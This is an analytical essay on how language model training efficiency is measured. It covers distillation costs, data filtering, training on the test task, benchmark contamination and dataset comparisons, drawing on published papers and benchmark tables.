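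If the teacher is already publicly available, a developer needs compute only for the teacher's predictions and the student's training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts only these two steps and finds that the teacher's predictions take most of the compute. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured energy instead of FLOP and found that distillation was less efficient than ordinary fine-tuning in one-off runs. It became competitive only when several students or repeated runs shared the teacher's outputs.

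Someone who only downloads Minitron 4B cares about its score and the cost of running it, because all of the training is already done.

### Distillation with equal total compute

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tested whether distillation produces better models than ordinary training with the same compute. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's held-out loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only by changing the teacher's own loss.

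If the teacher's training compute isn't counted, distillation gives the lower loss until the student's compute reaches a level that rises with the student's size, after which ordinary training catches up. With enough text, ordinary training reaches the best loss possible for a model of that size, while distillation does so only with an ideal teacher. If the teacher's training compute is counted and the teacher is used for only one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss.

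Busbridge and colleagues say this should be expected, since otherwise learning from another model would beat training directly on the text. Their law doesn't quite cover Minitron, because their students started from random parameters, while Minitron started from its parent's. The law also predicts loss, and a student might gain more on benchmarks than on loss.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens each, and used each one to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from both the actual next token and the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens. Benchmark scores improved more readily than loss on text like the training data, and even weak teachers helped. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student raised the student's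 average score over 15 benchmarks by 1.5% in relative terms.

That doesn't make it a good use of compute. Training this teacher takes as much compute as training the student, and generating its predictions takes another third of that amount. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion takes less compute in total, and it raised the average score from 40.1% to 41.9%, a relative gain of about 4.5%.

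Stronger teachers weren't always better. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters improved the student's score by 4.3%, and the one with 8 billion improved it by only 2.8%. Busbridge's group saw a similar reversal and attributed it to a gap in learning ability, where the student can no longer imitate the teacher well enough to benefit. Lu and Liu's 1.7-billion-parameter teacher wouldn't be much use for making a model of the same size, because its own score of 43.2% is already higher than its student's.

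### Distilled reasoning models

The case for distillation is stronger in post-training, where the student has already learned from trillions of tokens and needs far fewer examples from its teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 to reason at length through reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. It trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

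DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that it also used to train R1. Most were reasoning problems solved by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these smaller models. To test whether they needed the larger model's examples, it also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

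| | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Distillation into the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder part of GPQA) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on all four tests, by a wide margin on AIME and LiveCodeBench. A larger model seems to discover good reasoning methods through trial and error more easily than a smaller one, but the smaller one can still learn them from examples. The comparison used a single reinforcement learning run with one recipe, so it doesn't show the best that reinforcement learning can do with a 32-billion-parameter model.

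Uncounted compute is also a much smaller problem here than for Minitron. Qwen2.5 32B has about as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 has active ones, and Alibaba trained it on slightly more text. Its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, so counting all of the teacher's pretraining would only about double the student's total. But the smallest student in the family has 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and the teacher's pretraining took about 20 times as much compute as that student's own.

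The student's extra training can take very little compute. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training phi-4 on another 16 billion tokens, which took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining it. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), examples from R1 and from OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort worked about equally well, so an open-weight teacher was roughly as useful as a closed one. Examples from o3-mini at high effort worked better but also made the student's answers longer, so each answer takes more compute to generate.

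Newer work combines the two methods. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the student, Qwen3-4B, writes its own answers, and a Qwen3-8B model that has already had reinforcement learning scores them token by token. The compute formula in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds up the compute for training the student, running the teacher to score the answers, and writing the answers. For this pair, the total is about 48 billion FLOP per token. Ordinary reinforcement learning would take about 40 billion if it also ran a frozen copy of the student to limit how much the student changes.

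The teacher adds perhaps 20% to the work per token, but training can still be faster overall because the student learns from the teacher to write shorter answers. However, a teacher can be too concise. A version of the teacher trained to give even shorter answers was about as accurate as the original, but its student did worse.

### Better data without a teacher's text

Choosing data well also makes small models more efficient, so help from larger models explains only part of their efficiency. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested this with phi-1.5, a general-purpose successor to phi-1 with the same number of parameters. They trained one version on filtered web text and code, one mostly on synthetic textbooks, and one on both. The table also includes Falcon-RW, a model of the same size trained on the full web collection that Microsoft filtered to get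 most of its web text.

| | Falcon-RW (full web data) | Filtered data only | Mostly synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 28.2 | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| MMLU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| WinoGrande | 60.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K | below 3 | below 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

Filtering added about five points on ARC Challenge and MMLU, although the model trained on filtered data used only 15% of the web collection. The gain on HumanEval is less informative, because Microsoft's filtered data also included code. Text written by a larger model improved scores much more, and it raised the GSM8K score from near zero to 40%.

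The filter had some outside help, since it followed phi-1's method, in which GPT-4 graded samples. But grading 100,000 samples takes very little compute, and people could have done it. Human-written material was also valuable in phi-4. Abdin and colleagues found that questions collected from people improved the model substantially more than synthetic ones. Many of those questions lacked accurate solutions, though, so the team had a language model write the answers.

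## Scores before and after the same practice on the test task

The exercises that helped phi-1 so much on HumanEval are an example of test-task training, or training on material that resembles a benchmark's task but doesn't include its questions. Developers do this to different degrees, so part of the apparent advantage of a better training recipe may just be better preparation for the test. One way to check is to give every model the same practice and then retest them.

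In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave 56 base models the same practice on the test task. Before the practice, newer models beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K at equal compute. Afterwards, the gap was about half a point on each test. For these models and tests, the newer training recipes' advantage seems to have come mostly from preparation that any developer could easily have added. The result is weaker on harder tests, and other experiments have found differences between recipes that remain after further practice.

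### How developers train on the test task

Training on the test task is often a side effect of ordinary decisions about data, and it isn't cheating. The pretraining data for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores of trial models, which favours text that helps with benchmarks even if nobody sets out to find it.

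*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more explicit method, which measures how similar 10 million documents are to benchmark examples, trains a classifier to predict that similarity, and filters the whole collection with the classifier. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so a developer can tailor pretraining data to a test without training on its questions.

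### The regression and the practice data

Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split their models at November 2023. The models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and all have published token counts, so the usual 6ND formula gives their compute. The regression is

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θT + r + ε

where A is the score, C is compute, r is the score from guessing and ε is random noise. Models are assumed to guess until log C reaches c, after which the score rises in a straight line with slope α. T is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

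The researchers then fine-tuned every model, making three passes over one of two sets of practice data:

- For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, or 30 million tokens, from the training sets of other benchmarks.
- For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples, or 200 million tokens.

Three passes over the larger set amount to only 0.2% of the text in Pythia's pretraining and 0.004% of the text in Llama 3 8B's. Yet some older models that had been guessing gained 10 points or more, while newer models improved much less. When the researchers reran the regression, θ was about half a point on both tests and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

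The choice of date hardly changes the result. With the date moved to September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models still led by 6–7 points on MMLU and 15–16 on GSM8K, and the same practice cut those leads to 1.4 points or less. Splitting the models by language gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mostly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 or 13 on GSM8K, and the practice removed nearly all of that lead. But none of the newer models has more than 20 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the largest ones.

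### Creating the gap on purpose

If training on the test task caused the gap between older and newer models, giving that training to only some models should create a gap too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the older models with copies they had fine-tuned for one pass over the practice data. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. The larger lead makes sense because every copy had trained on the test task, while some of the newer models may not have. Further fine-tuning of both groups cut the lead to 0.6 points.

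A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K scores was right 73.9% of the time. When the older models had first practised on 64,000 examples, it was right only 52.5% of the time, which is about chance.

The second check changed the format of the test instead of the models. MMLU normally lists four options and asks the model to pick a letter. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options and the program checks which answer text it finds most probable. The researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's format:

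| Newer models' lead, in points | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in every column, so the newer models' lead came from handling the format better. Converting MMLU to the cloze format cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. At equal compute, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't seem to know much more than the older ones.

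I find this check more convincing than the fine-tuning result because it doesn't change the models. GSM8K has no equivalent check, and its practice data could have taught the models mathematics as well as the format.

### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

The practice also removed most of the differences between three model families whose training data probably contained very different amounts of test-like material. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which likely contains little of it. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web text, which may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining included instruction data. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 scored clearly higher than the other two families for the same compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU. After the practice, scores in all three families rose with compute along nearly the same line.

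This helps explain the low ceiling in Pythia's scaling law for GSM8K, since raw scores reflect both what the models could learn and how little their training text had prepared them for word problems. Some of the developer effects in the MIT regression may also reflect preparation for the test.

The practice also makes progress look smaller. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all 56, and measured the area between the two lines. The practice shrank that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The older models could therefore gain most of the apparent improvement in the use of compute since November 2023 from a short fine-tuning run.

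Compute also became a better predictor of scores. Among the older models, a straight-line fit of MMLU score against log compute had an R² of 0.63, meaning it explained 63% of the variation. The R² rose to 0.80 after 6,400 practice examples, 0.91 after 16,000 and 0.95 after 64,000. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.52 to 0.86 after 320,000 examples.

Making recipes more equal doesn't explain all of that rise. Practice also lets much smaller models beat chance, which shortens the flat stretch of chance-level scores that a straight line can't fit. On MMLU, scores began to climb at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after practice, down from 1.3 × 10²². The main regression allows for a flat stretch and for a model's date, and its R² on the raw scores was already 0.94. The wide range of compute among these models also raises R², as it did in the MIT data.

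### Harder tests

The same researchers repeated the analysis on five harder benchmarks without collecting new practice data. For MATH Level 5, they used the models fine-tuned on mathematics, and for the other four, they used the models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

| | Newer models' lead before practice | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
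| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, most of the lead remained after the practice and was still statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice didn't match these tests well enough. For example, most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

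That supports their explanation but doesn't quite settle it, because newer models may also be better at hard questions in ways that this practice doesn't teach. Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 as their tests, so we can't assume that the progress they measured would also shrink sixfold.

### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

The adjustment assumes that all models are equally prepared for the test after enough practice. This holds only if the gains from training on the test task eventually level off and there is enough practice data to reach that point. A sceptic could object that heavy fine-tuning overwrites whatever made the newer models better.

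Practice on the test task clearly doesn't erase all differences between models, since scores after practice still rise steeply with compute. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) offer better evidence in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured models' loss on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange posts and scientific papers from 2025, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Among base models, the ranking by loss before any fine-tuning closely matched the rankings by benchmark score after it. The practice therefore seems to reveal existing differences. But loss on general text is a broad measure, and practice could still erase differences in a narrower skill.

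Fine-tuning can also harm some models more than others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did 2–3% worse on several tests than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the copy from 1.5 trillion. In small models they trained themselves, changing the parameters by the same amount did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted.

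Newer models are usually more over-trained, so this could bias the adjustment against them. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a similar problem when their standard learning rate made Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other newer models worse, so they used a lower one. They also tried giving each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU, while leaving the older models unchanged. This moved the gap only from half a point against the newer models to half a point in their favour.

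The strongest evidence against a general catch-up comes from Nvidia. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one without dedicated reasoning data. For the others, 20% of the text was questions with reasoned answers. They then fine-tuned all the models the same way on high-quality reasoning examples, and also trained two with reinforcement learning.

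| Average score | No reasoning data in pretraining | Large mixed set of reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 29.9 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

Each stage used different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The gap didn't close at any stage. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the first model's score from 29.9 to only 34.0, still below that of the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data.

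The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. One involved 200 billion tokens, a thousand times the size of the mathematics set that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. A few million tokens of examples can teach a model to answer with a letter, but fine-tuning on a small set evidently can't replace that much practice in reasoning. The fine-tuning may also have suited the first model badly, since effective practice shouldn't lower a model's scores. The model averaged 47.1% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro straight after pretraining, but scored 41.1% and 36.7% after all its post-training. The set-ups differed, so this comparison is inexact.

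### Which score matters to users

The raw score is the relevant one for someone who downloads a model and uses it unchanged, since that person doesn't benefit from what the model could have learned. Zhang and colleagues agree that raw scores remain useful for judging whether a model is ready to use. The gap between newer and older models also isn't limited to base models, which few people use directly. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before practice on the test task, and by 0.1 and 2.7 after all the models had the same practice.

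How much a lead in scores matters to users depends on the skill being tested. Choosing the letter of the right answer is rarely useful outside exams, so an MMLU lead that disappears in the cloze format matters little. A model that can already work through arithmetic problems is more useful than one that needs further training first. The newer recipes' lead on GSM8K was therefore a real advantage for users, even though other models could match it with a little training.

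Many developers and companies fine-tune a model for their own task before using it. For them, the adjusted score is a better guide than the raw score, which can mislead them. On MMLU, the adjustment moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the ranking of 56, and it moved one model by 16.

### Later models

Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They asked whether different benchmarks rank the models in the same order, rather than comparing old models with new ones.

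Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.52 on the raw scores and 0.76 after practice. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before practice and 88% after. A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in raw scores and 86% after practice, and models trained with more compute tended to score higher on it. Among the Qwen models alone, the factor accounted for 93%.

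So preparation still distorted comparisons among models from 2024, and the models' ranking remained related to compute after the researchers removed that distortion. But the choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers excluded six benchmarks for anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than 20% of the models. Most of the remaining tests are multiple-choice, and none requires long reasoning.

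### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Reasoning tests often have no training set, and the choice of substitute matters a great deal. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of several public collections. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They therefore developed a form of practice that needs only one question with a known answer:

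1. The model attempts that one question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. This teaches it the format.
2. The model then writes 32 answers to each test question. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers that agree with the most common one, without using the real answer.

The first step can be essential. On a set of hospital cases with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model trained with only the second step learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. The training rewarded answers that matched each other, so repeating one diagnosis earned the reward.

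To check whether learning from the test questions inflated scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where the models scored almost as well. The choice of the one labelled example changed the score by less than a point.

They then compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had trained further for reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in published scores. After every model had the same practice, their lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat some of them. On MATH-500, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5%. A version already trained with reinforcement learning went from a published 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap between the two fell from 49.4 points to under 6.

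Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. I would be more cautious, because several of the recipes they tested are themselves reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the base model caught up after similar training. The experiment does show that very little of this training can be enough, and that elaborate versions of it added little. The original gains may still have been useful to people running the models as released.

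The exception was DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which kept a consistent lead after the practice. That fits DeepSeek's own comparison, in which distillation beat reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already sometimes produces, while distillation can train it on new ones from a teacher model. The test may understate the benefit of distillation, because Wang and Heckel cut answers off at about 3,000 tokens and distilled reasoning models tend to write long answers.

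The method has no good way to reward computer code, because two correct programs can look different and a majority vote can't count them as the same answer. The reasoning comparisons all used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether practice would close the gaps between larger models.

### When the test itself is in the training data

Contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark questions themselves, is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found between newer and older models. Newer models could have seen more of the questions, since popular benchmarks spread across the web over time. But a model that had memorised the answers to MMLU should also do well in the cloze format, and the newer models' lead nearly disappeared there. Newer models also led on GPQA, whose creators restrict access to the questions,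 and on MuSR, which was too new to have spread far. Both leads disappeared after the models had the same practice on the test task.

Test set contamination can still have a large effect on an individual model. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. For each number of copies, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the test solutions and estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. That estimate was 3.594 for clean text. Almost all the models trained with just one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that so, if the estimate is taken literally, one copy reduced the loss more than unlimited compute on clean text would.

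This depends on extrapolating a curve from only five model sizes, and the limit applies only to that collection of web text. A clean collection with more mathematics would probably have a lower limit.

Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than models that had not seen the test. Their scores jumped only at around 100 copies. A model gets a mark only if it writes a whole solution that ends in the right answer, so guessing each token slightly better isn't enough. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

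The amount of test data in the training text also matters. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so one copy made up 0.02% of the largest model's training text. It would make up about one token in ten million of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 8B. Adding fresh text weakened the effect in the experiment, but larger models gained more from a given number of copies when the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed, so one can't simply scale these thresholds up to a model with billions of parameters.

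Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but raised it for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models learned from the new problems but also forgot some of the solutions they had memorised. Giving every model the same practice may therefore expose heavy contamination instead of hiding it.

Practising on the test questions doesn't have this safeguard, which is a problem for Wang and Heckel's results on Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, accurately completed the text of more than half of them. If the model also remembers solutions, a majority vote could reward it for recalling them, and the base model could catch up partly for that reason. This objection applies less to the Llama result, because *Reasoning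 or Memorization?* proposes contamination to explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning so differently from Llama models.

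## The same model trained on different data

The most direct way to measure what data contributes is to train the same model several times and change only the text. Researchers who have done this find that a better dataset can raise a model's average benchmark score by several points without extra compute. But much of the gain often comes from a few tests, and the dataset that scores best with small models isn't always best for larger ones.

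### Nine datasets, one training procedure

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained dense models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on nine public datasets. Models of the same size had the same architecture, optimiser settings and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so differences in their scores could only come from the data or chance.

After training on 300 billion tokens, the datasets ranked in much the same order at every model size, based on average scores across 11 tests. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ and the university-led DCLM, two heavily filtered collections of web pages, came first. FineWeb-Edu and HPLT-2.0, also made from web pages, came next, followed by two older mixed collections, the Pile and SlimPajama. CommonCorpus and Comma, both collections of freely licensed text, did worse. MixtureVitae, a mostly freely licensed collection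 with a lot of maths, code, reasoning and instruction data, was the exception. It ranked near the bottom for the smallest models but about level with FineWeb-Edu for the largest.

The table shows some of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, together with two that other developers trained.

| Model or dataset | Compute (FLOP) | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
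| Nemotron-CC-HQ, 1 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²² | 67 | 52 | 60 | 69 |
| DCLM, 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²² | 64 | 40 | 47 | 68 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²² | 60 | 32 | 23 | 67 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 57 | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| MixtureVitae, 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 56 | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.1 × 10²³ | 66 | 50 | 60 | 68 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 4.1 × 10²² | 52 | 27 | 19 | 58 |

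With a trillion training tokens, Nemotron-CC-HQ beats FineWeb-Edu by 7 points overall but by only 2 on the nine tests other than MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Nezhurina and colleagues note that those two tests are especially sensitive to instruction-like text in the training data. Nemotron-CC-HQ contains a lot of such text, combining 0.6 trillion tokens of real web text with 0.5 trillion tokens of question-and-answer material that a language model wrote from web pages (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Nemotron-CC*). Part of its lead therefore probably comes from preparation for those two tests. Such preparation probably also helps MixtureVitae, which matches FineWeb-Edu overall only because of MMLU and CommonsenseQA and is 5 points behind on the rest.

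### Matching SmolLM2 with an eleventh of the compute

The model trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ scored slightly higher than SmolLM2-1.7B, which Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens. It was ahead on eight of the 11 tests, tied on two and behind only on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage.

The elevenfold saving is so large partly because adding tokens is an inefficient way to improve a model this small. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 550 billion tokens would reach the same loss as SmolLM2 with about a quarter of the compute. SmolLM2 may also have learned things the 11 tests don't measure, since they don't properly cover code, maths or long documents.

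The saving also leaves out the compute used to produce the data. Nvidia used a 12-billion-parameter model to write the question-and-answer pairs, and writing 0.5 trillion tokens with it takes at least 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is slightly more than Nezhurina's group used to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nvidia has published the dataset, though, so later developers don't have to repeat the work.

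Training procedure also matters at this size. Hugging Face had earlier trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Nezhurina and colleagues used 14% fewer tokens of the same two datasets and scored higher on both, with 54.8% against 50.6% on C4 and 56.7% against 54.1% on FineWeb-Edu. Changing the training procedure raised the C4 score by 4.2 points, while switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu under the new procedure added only 1.9. Nezhurina and colleagues had tuned their settings on these two datasets, so the settings may suit the other datasets less well.

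EuroLLM-1.7B scored 5 points lower than the shorter FineWeb-Edu run despite using 13 times as much compute, perhaps partly because it is multilingual and the tests are mostly in English. Nezhurina and colleagues use EuroLLM to warn against judging a training recipe by how steeply scores rise from a developer's small model to its large one.

Suppose one developer's models score 50% at 10²² FLOP and 70% at 10²³, while another developer's models score 60% and 70%. The first developer's line is twice as steep, but only because its smaller model scored lower. Extending both lines to 10²⁴ FLOP would give 90% and 80%, although the results are no evidence that the first developer has a better way to train large models.

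### How a quality filter works

Most of these web datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and keep a small part of it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, made DCLM in three steps:

1. They extracted the text from each page, used simple rules to remove spam and other junk, and deleted near-duplicates.
2. They trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from instruction data and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages.
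3. They scored every remaining page with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

The classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it takes little compute to run on trillions of tokens. It still worked better than more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was helpful. The choice of good examples mattered a lot. Using Wikipedia articles as the examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average over 22 tests, corrected for guessing, from 41.0 to 35.7. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered it from 41.0 to 38.7.

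A filter that favours explanations and instructions might also let in more benchmark questions. Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and retrained the model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions don't explain DCLM's results on that test.

Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by filtering web pages for educational value, much as Microsoft had filtered phi-1's code. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with a focus on school-level knowledge, and a small classifier trained on those grades scored the whole collection in 6,000 GPU-hours (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Hugging Face kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which held 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, this filter raised ARC scores from 46% to 57% and MMLU scores from 33% to 37%.

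Nezhurina and colleagues measured only 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, for what appears to be the same FineWeb-Edu model. The scores probably differ because Hugging Face used a cloze format and Nezhurina's team didn't. If so, the filter helped the model learn some of the material but not how to answer by picking a letter.

Filtering also changes which text a model predicts well. Compared with models trained on the unfiltered collection, the FineWeb-Edu models had lower loss on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but higher loss on general web pages and social media.

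Models trained on strictly filtered data eventually run short of new text. DCLM has 3.8 trillion tokens, but Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion remain after duplicates are thoroughly removed. A model gains less and less from text it has already seen about four times. Su and colleagues therefore combined three classifiers and kept every page that at least one rated highly. Their full dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens gave about the same MMLU score as DCLM and had four times as much unique real text.

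### How often small runs pick the right dataset

No developer can afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so developers usually compare small models and assume that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* with 1,050 models. They used 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which vary the starting parameters and the order of the text. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters.

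Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, using about 2% of the compute of the full-size runs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Some of these errors probably don't matter much, because the datasets were nearly equal. Even at 1 billion parameters, repeated runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. The 80% success rate also doesn't mean that small runs will identify the single best dataset 80% of the time, since the top few may be hard to tell apart.

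How well small models predict the better dataset also depends on the test. Tiny models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, while HellaSwag needed much larger ones. On BoolQ, small runs did little better than chance at this.

For tests that small models almost always fail, comparing the probability they assigned to the correct answer worked better than comparing their accuracy. This raised the rate of correct predictions from about chance to 80% on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, but didn't help on two maths tests.

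Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models, and none led to better choices between datasets than a comparison at a single model size with the same compute. Fitting a scaling law could in principle show that one dataset will overtake another, which a comparison at one size can't do.

Li and colleagues found similar agreement over a wider range of sizes. Across ten ways of preparing data, the scores of models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores of 7-billion-parameter models. The correlation was 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters. Testing data on small models can still give the wrong result, because anyone who had tested MixtureVitae only on models with 130 million parameters would have rejected it.

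### Whether a data advantage grows with compute

In the open-sci-ref models, the gaps between datasets widened as the models got larger. In Li and colleagues' results, a gap also widened with longer training. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM led one trained on FineWeb-Edu by 5.4 points after 140 billion tokens and by 7.0 after 280 billion, on the same 22-test average.

The gap in points between two datasets can widen without the better one saving a larger share of compute. If the better dataset always added 0.5 to the log-odds of a score, it would raise 5% to 8%, 50% to 62% and 95% to 97%, so the gap would grow and then shrink although the advantage stayed the same. Small models score close to chance on many tests, where even a large advantage barely changes the score.

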